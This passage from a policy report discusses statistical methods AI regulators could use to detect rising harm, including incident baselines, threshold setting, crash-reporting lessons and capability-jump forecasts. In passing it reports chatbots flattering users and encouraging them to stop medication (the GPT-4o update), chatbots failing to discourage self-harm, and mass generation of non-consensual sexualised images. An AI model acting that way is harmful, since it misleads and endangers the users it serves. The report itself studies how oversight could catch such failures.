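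A firm's past record is even less useful as a baseline when the firm is growing fast, because incidents rise with exposure. The regulator can correct for this in the cumulative-sum formula by multiplying both averages by the growth in exposure. This does not correct for changes in people's willingness to report incidents, which also affect raw totals, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

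Growth also limits how much a regulator can learn from a firm's history. Silva and Maro say that analysts should allow for extra uncertainty in the baseline when the historical group is less than five times as large as the group they plan to monitor. If a developer's use doubles every year, all its past use adds up to about as much as the coming year's, so it would never reach five times that amount, however long the regulator waited.

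New models also make older incident data less comparable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalculating baselines monthly or quarterly and after events such as model updates. This keeps the comparison relevant, but it discards data when the regulator already has little, and it can hide a gradual rise in incidents. If incidents rise by 10% each quarter and the baseline rises with them, the count may never look unusual, even though it doubles in about two years.

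A firm can be compared with its peers from its first quarter, and industry-wide growth affects this comparison less. The method works well with 160 hospital trusts, but with five developers, one bad firm raises the average. If four firms have 2 incidents per million users and the fifth has 7, the average is 3, so the four ordinary firms look unusually good. If all five release a risky new feature in the same season, their rates rise together and none stands out.

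Peers may also differ for innocent reasons. After Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients, researchers piloted a system to monitor death rates among doctors' patients. It flagged many doctors who had done nothing wrong, some of whom looked after elderly people in care homes. A developer whose product helps people in mental distress could stand out for a similar reason.

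*A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) describes a method for detecting unusual rises in sick leave at many companies. It fits one model to all of them while letting each have its own normal level. Methods of this kind usually use data from the other companies to help estimate the normal level of a company with little history. This would help set a baseline for a new AI developer, but only to the extent that the few existing developers resemble it.

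The third option is to forecast the count from factors such as usage, season and the age of the product. Bank supervisors use this type of baseline when they count the days on which a bank's losses exceeded the bank's own forecast. Forecasts can in principle account for growth, but the choice of model matters a great deal. One algorithm typically produced about twice as many false positives as two others in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, which used at least eight years of data on each disease.

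AI incident data are much sparser. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to model press-reported incidents with self-driving cars, for which California publishes the miles driven. They had 75 incidents over 128 months, with none in 57% of the months, and reports came an average of 170 days late. For deepfakes they had no measure of use, so they estimated it from the popularity of deepfake software on a code-sharing site. They concluded that statistical models alone could not determine how serious a risk had become, and that experts should judge this with the models' help. A forecast also provides no information about a capability that no earlier AI model had.

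For most frontier developers, none of the three baselines is good enough to set a precise threshold. A developer's own history is probably the least bad, if it is adjusted for exposure and treated with the caution that Heidema and colleagues recommend. Peers are a useful check, because a rise at one firm means something different if its rivals show the same rise.

### When incidents come in clusters

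The calculations above assume that incidents are independent. The chatbot company in this report's opening example received about 60 reports a quarter, and its regulator acted when the count passed 90. Under the Poisson model, chance alone would push the count past 90 about once in 2,000 years. But in the bad quarter, 45 of the company's 120 reports described one widely shared episode. Real incidents cluster too, because a flaw in a model reaches all its users at once.

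Statisticians call variation beyond what the model predicts *overdispersion*. Suppose the agent company's counts still average 4 but their variance is 8, twice the Poisson value. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for clustered counts, an alert at 9 or more has a false positive rate of 7.3%, compared with 2.1% under the Poisson model.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues measure and correct for overdispersion with *z-scores*. A z-score is the number of standard errors between a figure and its baseline, so it puts incident counts, test results and survey answers on one scale. The simplest version for a count is (O − E)/√E, where O is the observed number and E the expected one. For 9 incidents when 4 were expected, it gives 2.5, and a score at least that high should occur by chance only 0.6% of the time. Spiegelhalter and colleagues prefer 2(√O − √E), which gives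 2.0 and implies a probability of 2.3%, close to the true 2.1%.

If firms differ only by chance, the average of their squared z-scores, φ, is about 1. If φ is 4, the typical firm lies about 2 standard errors from the baseline, and an ordinary threshold would flag a large share of the industry. The correction divides each z-score by √φ, so in this case a z-score of 3 becomes 1.5. Before calculating φ, the analyst replaces the most extreme z-scores, for example the top and bottom tenth, with the values at those cutoffs. Otherwise the worst firms could inflate φ enough to escape being flagged.

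A second correction usually fits the data better. It adds a fixed allowance, τ², for lasting differences between firms. The z-score becomes (y − t)/√(s² + τ²), where y is the firm's figure, t is the average across firms and s is the standard error. As a firm grows, s shrinks but τ does not, so a trivial difference will not trigger an alert just because a very large developer has enough users to make it statistically significant.

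Both corrections treat the existing spread between firms as normal, though some of it may be bad conduct. In the discussion of the paper, Sheila Bird objected that a regulator should find out what causes overdispersion and try to reduce it. Her objection is stronger for AI. If two of five developers are careless, the correction will widen the limits until neither stands out, and pulling in the top and bottom tenth of values hardly changes anything when there are only five firms.

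### Setting the threshold

Conventional levels such as 5% or 0.1% don't reflect what happens after an alert. Nicholas Longford made this criticism of the hospital system and asked for an explicit statement of how serious the consequences of each type of error are. Spiegelhalter and colleagues replied that any threshold involves some such weighing, but that formalising it would have been "a step too far" for the people they worked with.

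The calculation itself is short. Let M be the cost of a miss, C the cost of a needless inquiry, and π the probability, before seeing the count, that the developer has a real problem. The regulator should act when

(likelihood of the count if there is a problem) / (likelihood if there is not) > (1 − π)C / (πM)

For the agent company, the ratio on the left is 2^x / e^4, where x is the number of incidents. If π is 2% and a miss is ten times as bad as a needless inquiry, the right side is 4.9, and the lowest count that meets the condition is 9. The threshold in the original example therefore suits a regulator that weighs the two errors in roughly this way. The threshold rises to 12 if the two errors are equally bad and falls to 5 if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a needless inquiry.

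Because some steps in an inquiry cost more than others, one indicator should have a different threshold for each step. The agent company might get a desk review at 5 incidents and a formal investigation only at 12 or more, after officials had ruled out errors in the data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends that organisations monitoring AI systems write down how many false positives and misses they will tolerate, and record how many occur. False positives are easy to count, but to estimate misses the regulator has to examine some developers that raised no alert. England's healthcare regulator did this by inspecting a random sample of trusts as well as those its data had flagged. In 2006 inspectors found that trusts had wrongly declared compliance in 13% of the random checks and 26% of the targeted ones. The data had helped to target inspections, but had missed many problems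 at trusts that looked safe.

Staff numbers also limit how many false alarms a regulator can review. A threshold of 5 would flag the agent company in 37% of ordinary quarters. Ten such firms with 20 indicators each would generate about 300 needless desk reviews a year. Heidema and colleagues chose settings that would give at most two false positives a year across all 86 countries, because the epidemiologists considered that number manageable. A regulator that runs 2,400 tests a year and has time for about 50 needless desk reviews would need a false positive rate of about 2%.

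If that threshold is higher than the harms of misses and false alarms justify, the regulator is accepting extra misses because it is short of staff. It should publish both thresholds, so that legislators can see what a larger staff would catch. Meanwhile, it can drop its weakest indicators, which frees time without making the remaining ones less sensitive.

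## Incident rates as an indicator

The number of incidents reported to a regulator equals the number of times people use a product, multiplied by the rate of harm per use and the share of harms that people report. A regulator that wants to know whether the product has become more dangerous is interested in the rate of harm per use, but a change in any of the three can trigger an alert.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate them for Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They estimated the totals by combining user numbers with OpenAI's figures on how many people raise the subject and how well its models respond. They also searched for matching incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from press reports.

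| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Incidents in the database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

The share of conversations that were harmful fell by almost half from 2024 to 2025, yet the number of incidents in the database rose sixfold. Part of the rise is explained by use, which tripled. The rest came from more frequent reporting, since the database held 3.6 times as many incidents per harmful conversation in 2025 as in 2024. Several suicides, and the lawsuits that followed, had brought news coverage to the subject.

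The estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT and that 0.15% of weekly users raised the subject in each year. Mengesha and colleagues give a probability of only 59% to their finding that use grew while harm per use fell, and 10% to the possibility that harm per use rose. Still, a regulator that relied on the database would have investigated a product for getting worse when it was probably improving, and one that relied on harm per use would have done nothing while the number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million a year. Regulators need both the rate and the total, because a rise in the rate suggests that something about the product has changed, while a rise in the total may justify action even if the product is the same.

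### Correcting a count

Abraham and colleagues built a method to correct incident counts for late reports, growing use and publicity. They tried it on the self-driving incidents described in the previous section.

The correction for late reports estimates how many incidents have happened but not yet been reported. Suppose that by the end of a quarter, a regulator has usually received 60% of the reports it will ever get for that quarter. If it has 45, it can expect a final total of about 75. But this works only if reporting delays stay the same. If people start to report faster, so that 80% of reports arrive by the end of the quarter, an ordinary quarter with 60 incidents will produce 48 reports by then, and the correction will overestimate the total as 80. The delays in the driving data varied widely. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies that half of the incidents became public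 within about 17 days, while a quarter took more than three months.

To correct for use, they divided incidents by the miles that self-driving cars had driven in California. They did not adjust for publicity in the driving case because they judged that bursts of press attention were too short to matter. In a second case, on deepfakes, they used the number of Google searches for the subject to estimate how much of a rise in incidents was due to attention. This adjustment can remove part of a real increase, because people also search for deepfakes more when deepfakes do more damage.

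California allows a rare check on the results, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. The press-based count hardly followed the official one. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving in step. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.20, which chance could explain. Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into six phases, from no known incidents to frequent, uncontrolled harm. The two series agreed in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

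The comparison between the press reports and the official record supports mandatory reporting more strongly than it counts against counting incidents, because the official record that exposed the weakness of the press reports is itself a count. Abraham and colleagues instead take the comparison as a reason to prefer expert panels to count-based triggers. Some of the mismatch also comes from differences in coverage, since the press-based series included crashes of supervised Teslas and a few incidents outside California.

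The case for the experts is weaker. Abraham and colleagues acted as the panel themselves and identified three turning points from the incident reports: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and Cruise's exit in 2023. They already knew this history, and they concede that these were changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. Nobody has tested whether a panel would spot a rising risk sooner than a formula would. Abraham and colleagues' own design also keeps a role for thresholds, since a high estimated chance of rapid growth could prompt a review by people, which is close to a statistical trigger for a desk review.

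Even with the mileage known, the trend was unclear. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall between late 2020 and late 2024, but the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

### Harms that never become an incident

Some harms don't appear in the count at all. Gomez and colleagues wrote an eight-step procedure for deciding whether an AI incident needs international coordination, then ran ten incidents through it. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither. Along the way they identified four features of existing rules that let serious harm pass unnoticed:

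- Most rules require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn whether anybody was hurt.
- Rules judge incidents one at a time. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One image might rate as moderate harm, but millions of them do not. EU rules for financial firms avoid this problem by making firms add together computer failures that share a cause.
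- Some thresholds are impossible to measure in practice, such as the EU's "infringement of obligations" that protect fundamental rights. Others, such as California's 50 deaths or serious injuries, are measurable but leave out a breach that causes psychological harm to thousands.
- Rules look for separate events even where harm is continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania.

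A rate would help most with harms that are continuous or that add up over many users, which is why Gomez and colleagues propose the tolerance-based monitoring described in the first section. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way, but industry-wide monitoring became possible only after international rules sorted losses into common categories. AI developers have no such categories. OpenAI has published figures on risk factors for mental illness, and Anthropic on conversations that could undermine users' control over their own lives, so a regulator cannot use these figures to compare the two companies. Each figure is also a single snapshot, so it provides no baseline.

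In a continuous series, a change in the software that looks for signs of psychosis could also be mistaken for a change in users' mental health. Suppose the measured 0.07% of users includes 0.03% who are wrongly flagged. If an update raises the share of users wrongly flagged to 0.06%, the measured figure will rise to 0.10%, an increase of more than 40%, although users are no worse off. With hundreds of millions of users, random variation would be tiny, so the increase would be highly significant in a statistical test.

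The study is better at showing how rules miss harm than how to avoid false positives. Its ten incidents were hand-picked and judged by the people who wrote the procedure, so they cannot be used to estimate how often tolerance-based monitoring would raise false alerts.

### Comparing developers by their share of reports

A regulator can avoid some of these corrections by comparing developers over the same period, because publicity about chatbots in general should raise reports about all of them. Dai and colleagues designed a test for such comparisons. It checks whether a group's share of reports, μ, is greater than βμ₀, where μ₀ is the group's share of users and β is a factor that the regulator chooses. Their examples group people by traits such as age and sex, but the groups could equally be the customers of each developer.

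Suppose a developer has 10% of all chatbot users and β is 2, so the regulator wants an alert only if the developer's true share of reports exceeds 20%. One version of the test keeps a running score, as a cumulative-sum chart does. Each new report changes the score by

ln(1 + λ(x − βμ₀))

where x is 1 if the report concerns this developer and 0 if it concerns a rival, and λ is the weight given to new reports. The test adjusts λ as it goes, but if λ stays at 0.5, a report about the developer adds 0.34 and a report about a rival subtracts 0.11. The alert comes when the score passes ln(n/α), where n is the number of groups and α is the highest acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. With five developers and an α of 10%, that line is 3.9. If the developer really accounts for 40% of reports, the score will get there after about 55 reports.

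The test's limit on false positives holds however long the regulator keeps monitoring. A cumulative-sum chart has no such guarantee because it discards the evidence from good quarters, but this lets it react sooner when a developer with a long clean record gets worse. If a large and a small developer are equally harmful, the test will usually flag the large one first.

An alert from this test shows only that a developer has more than its share of reports. To infer harm from reports, Dai and colleagues use the *report-to-incidence ratio*, the number of reports per actual case of harm. If the ratio for one developer's customers is at most b times the average, their true rate of harm is at least β/b times the average. In the first section's example, β/b was 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4.

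Dai and colleagues tried the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, at dates between late February and late April 2021, depending on the version of the test and the value of β. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group at greatest risk. But Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to look for. A regulator that searched hundreds of possible side effects would need stricter thresholds, and therefore more reports.

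Dai and colleagues' second example used 183,000 applicants whom three large American mortgage lenders had turned down. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The applications were real, but they simulated who would complain, which let them check whether each alert was correct. With β at 1.2, the running-score version needed about 400 to 640 reports on average to flag a group, and the first group it flagged suffered roughly 1.7 times the average harm. With β at 1.8, it needed between 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

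The simulation also produced a near failure when applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain. In that case, a faster version of the test, with β set to 1.6, first flagged groups whose harm averaged only 1.05 times the norm. Those groups did send more than their share of reports, but much of the excess came from people with no good claim to a loan.

A regulator of AI developers could collect such reports directly from users. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that an organisation gather reports about one system, look for patterns, and act when a pattern meets conditions set in advance. They point to April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew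 the update after about a week. Social media drew attention to this failure because it was widespread and made for entertaining posts. Subtler failures, or ones that affect few people, may never get that attention, and no public system for aggregating reports about AI is in mainstream use yet.

### How America counts automated-driving crashes

The nearest working example is the crash-reporting order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. The order covers fully automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. It applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds before a crash. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian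 or another vulnerable road user. For automated vehicles, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed away within five days, and many less serious crashes monthly. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) gives the agency's estimate of about 9,600 reports a year from 110 companies.

The current version took effect in June 2025 and requires less of companies than the previous one. Under the previous version, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, had to report every crash of an automated vehicle, however minor, and had to file a statement each month even if they had nothing to report. NHTSA relaxed the deadline because its staff often took several days to follow up, and because most companies already contacted it immediately after a notable crash.

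That makes sense for an agency that uses the reports to find individual crashes worth investigating, but it makes the reports harder to use for tracking crash rates. Fewer kinds of crash now qualify, so a lower count after June 2025 may not mean that cars are safer. Without the monthly statement, a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the new order for doing little about under-reporting. The order does reduce double counting, because several companies no longer have to report the same crash. But it requires companies to report only crashes, not miles driven, so NHTSA cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports.

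NHTSA also runs an older early-warning system, for which manufacturers submit quarterly figures, including deaths and injuries. The agency considers these figures inadequate for finding defects in automated driving. They do not show whether a vehicle had an automated system, they include a death only if someone has alleged a defect, and they arrive too late for a prompt investigation. A general register of software complaints would have the first of these weaknesses if it did not record which AI model was involved.

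NHTSA's latest investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows that a crash count can miss a fault that could kill a child. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. Waymo updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so a trigger based on crashes would not have detected the fault.

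The agency did have a count of violations. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software. This is weak evidence about the violation rate. If there had been 20 violations in the three months before that date and 30 in the year after it, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 60%.

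The repeat violations are, however, strong evidence about the repair. Waymo had told NHTSA that it had corrected the fault, so the expected number of further violations was close to zero, and the agency could see that something was wrong without mileage data or a long history. An AI regulator could use the same baseline when a developer announces that it has fixed a flaw, and a handful of repeat incidents would justify an information request.

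### The data a regulator would need

For most other purposes, a regulator would need figures that only developers hold:

- monthly use, in a unit that fits the harm (such as conversations about self-harm, or hours of unsupervised work by an agent), divided by model version and country;
- a record of each incident, with the date it happened, the date the company learned of it, and how the company found out;
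- notice of any change to reporting forms, monitoring software or definitions, with the old and new versions run side by side for a while to measure the difference;
- a statement for every period without incidents, so that silence has a clear meaning.

Everyone would also have to count incidents in the same way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as unsettled whether a failure that recurs or harms many people is one incident or many. If a flaw causes a model to give the same dangerous advice in 10,000 conversations, a regulator measuring harm should count 10,000 incidents, while one measuring how often developers make mistakes should count one. Either method can work, but if a developer switches between them, its reported incident rate could rise or fall sharply even if nothing else has changed.

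A developer that installs better monitoring may report more incidents without having become less safe, because it will find more of the incidents that occur. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) reports that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of 480 publicly known incidents, or 5%. The second figure probably understates what companies find, since problems they catch and fix themselves seldom reach a public database. A regulator could allow for changes in monitoring by comparing user complaints only with earlier user complaints, and monitor detections only with earlier monitor detections.

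Even with complete records, a regulator would not know what share of harms people report. A developer can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone complained. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 1.5 million conversations, in which fewer than 1 in 1,000 showed a severe potential to disempower the user. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain about 1,500 such conversations, and chance would typically move the number by about 39, or 2.6%. A 10% rise would be well outside that variation, provided the grading method stayed the same. Growth in use would not distort the result, because the rate is calculated per conversation. The regulator would have to regrade some of the conversations itself, with safeguards for users' privacy, so that the result did not depend solely on the developer's grading.

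Sampling works only for common harms. If one conversation in 10 million gave real help to someone building a weapon, a sample of 1.5 million would most likely contain no such conversations. For harms that rare, the regulator still depends on someone noticing and reporting a single case.

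## Capability jumps and compliance metrics as indicators

Some dangers are too rare to show up in any incident rate, but a regulator can still measure what a model is able to do before anyone misuses it. It could raise an alert when a new model turns out to be much more capable than expected. Such a rule needs an exact definition of a *capability jump*:

jump = (y − ŷ) / s

Here y is the new model's score, ŷ is the score the regulator forecast for that date from past models' scores, and s is the usual error of such forecasts. A jump of 2 means the new model's score exceeded the forecast by twice the usual error.

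To estimate s, the regulator can go back to earlier dates, forecast the capabilities of later models from the data available then, and take the root mean square of the errors. The research group Epoch AI used this procedure in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) to compare forecasting formulas, mostly over periods of up to six months. A trend line usually fits the models used to draw it better than it predicts the next one, so a regulator that estimated s from the fit alone would set it too low and get too many alerts.

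### A test on past models

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. A model scores higher for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The scale has no natural unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Suppose a regulator had expected the slower pace to continue from the score of o1-mini, one of those first models. If its usual error was 3 points and it raised an alert at a jump of 2, it would have seen this:

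| Model | Released | Score | Forecast | Gap | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 138.2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 144.6 | 139.9 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 | 140.2 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

The alert would have come with o3, seven months after the pace changed. If the regulator had already switched to the faster trend, o3 would have been only 2 points ahead of the forecast and would have raised no alert. A trigger of this kind therefore signals a change of pace only until the regulator adopts a new forecast.

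The scores are themselves uncertain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with a 90% confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is as wide as half a year of progress. The uncertainty is greatest for the most capable models, because few benchmarks are hard enough to test them, so a value of s taken from older models may be too small for the newest one.

### Measuring capability in hours

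METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses capability as human working time. It pays skilled people to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's *time horizon* as the task length at which that chance is 50%.

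*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now have a time horizon of about one working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A regulator would measure the gap between a model's horizon and the forecast in doublings. If its forecasts were usually wrong by half a doubling, a jump of 2, or twice the usual error, would mean that a model had arrived 3.6 months early.

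METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend under various assumptions about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. A systematic error in those human times, however, could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less for a trigger, because an error that raises every model's horizon equally leaves the gap unchanged.

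Changing the tasks is a more serious problem. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Growth over a year would be 4.6-fold at the first rate and 6.9-fold at the second. A regulator that scored a new model on the new tasks but took its forecast from the old ones could mistake the difference for a jump in capability.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, which would look like a jump of almost four doublings. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling takes real progress.

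In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its page as models without a measured time horizon, and warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update help make estimates in that range more reliable, but a regulator that wanted a score for every important model would have to commission the tests itself.

A high score also doesn't show how useful a model is outside the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met the standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that task lengths inferred from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times Google's.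 A regulator worried about cyberattacks would learn more from a jump on a cyberattack test than from one in a general index.

### How often the pace has changed

Epoch AI's April 2026 report fitted eight types of curve to four capability measures. Progress had sped up on three of them: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

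A separate analysis by Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 on the capabilities index and to October 2024 on METR's measure. There was one clear change of pace between 2023 and early 2026, so a trigger that the regulator updated after each change would have produced one cluster of alerts in about three years, which even a small staff could handle. But the agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three mostly test programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatically checked answers.

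There may have been a second change at Anthropic. When the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it split its own version of the index at an earlier model and compared the pace before and after, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of its method. The result depended heavily on where it made the split. METR later did a similar calculation with more models:

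| Analysis | Start of the later period | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| METR, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | October 2025 | 1.4 |

If the rule had called for an inquiry when the pace more than doubled, Anthropic could have avoided one by choosing Opus 4.5 as the dividing line, and a critic could have forced one by choosing Opus 4.6, which left only two months of data for the later period. The regulator would have to choose the method before seeing the score, and decide which models count. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fell on the old trend line, but its release didn't make Mythos Preview any less capable.

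METR's ratio of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the graph and found that a single leap with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits well. After a single leap, a developer has to catch up once with its safeguards, but if the pace has risen for good, it has to keep improving them faster.

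METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also gives an idea of what an inquiry into a jump would involve. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. At that rate, a regulator could examine five developers a year with about three full-time staff, which is feasible even for the 36-person unit at the AI Office. The public cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. A regulator could demand the same evidence and act on it without publishing it.

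### When every leading firm jumps

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

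A forecast based on the March scores would have raised an alert for both companies. But a new benchmark has no record of past forecasts, so nobody could have calculated s. The setup also changed the same model's score by almost 30 points, so a regulator that compared March's standard score with November's adapted one would have credited the model with an improvement that came partly from the setup.

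A regulator could ask human forecasters for its baseline instead. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated AI progress. Todd was more optimistic than most, and predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. With such a baseline, almost every major release would have raised an alert. If forecasters usually err in the same direction and by a reasonably stable amount, the regulator can add their average past error to the next forecast.

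A critic could say that if every leading firm triggers an alert, the regulator learns nothing about any of them. Suppose five developers have jumps of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.6 in the same quarter. No developer is far from the average of 2.2, so these figures don't help the regulator find the careless one.

Capability jumps can still justify questions, because safeguards and tests designed for weaker models may no longer be adequate. A regulator can ask all five developers which tests they repeated and whether their models have outgrown any of them. Sending every developer the same letter avoids casting suspicion on any of them. The AI Office's requests of August 2026 show that this is feasible.

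The critic's best reply is that the regulator could ask those questions at every major release, without a forecast. That is probably the better rule for a short information request. The size of the jump helps the regulator choose which releases to examine in depth when it can examine only a few.

### Thresholds for computing power and dangerous abilities

The EU's AI Act uses a simpler test, which presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. This threshold is fixed, so a model can exceed it even when its compute is no surprise. A developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, and the regulator needs neither a baseline nor an estimate of error.

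But computing power is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so a rule based on compute would have missed it. The threshold is better for deciding which developers have extra duties than for detecting that something has changed.

Developers also set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. They promise stronger safeguards once a model has a specified ability, such as automating AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given a model that rating, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

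These thresholds are based on a model's level of ability, which matters more for safety than how surprising that level is. A model could become able to help build a biological weapon exactly when forecasters expected, which would count as a jump of zero, while another could improve at chess far more than expected without endangering anyone.

The weakness of a capability threshold is that the developer decides whether its own model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator could treat any such disagreement between a developer and an outside reviewer as an event trigger for an information request.

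### Compliance metrics

A regulator can also track whether a developer does what the law or its own framework requires. Possible indicators include late filings, missed evaluations, and departures from a published safety framework. The baseline for these is zero breaches, much as it was for Waymo's repaired software. If a developer must file a risk summary every quarter and files two of the year's four late, the regulator can ask why without running a statistical test.

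Statistics help when a developer has many duties and every developer misses a few. Suppose a company has 200 filing deadlines a year, and companies in the industry typically miss 2% of such deadlines. Four late filings would be normal, but the probability of ten or more by chance would be below 1%.

A count of filings can show whether a developer reported on time, but someone has to read the reports to judge their quality. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, so a count would have shown full compliance. But METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and concluded that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on.

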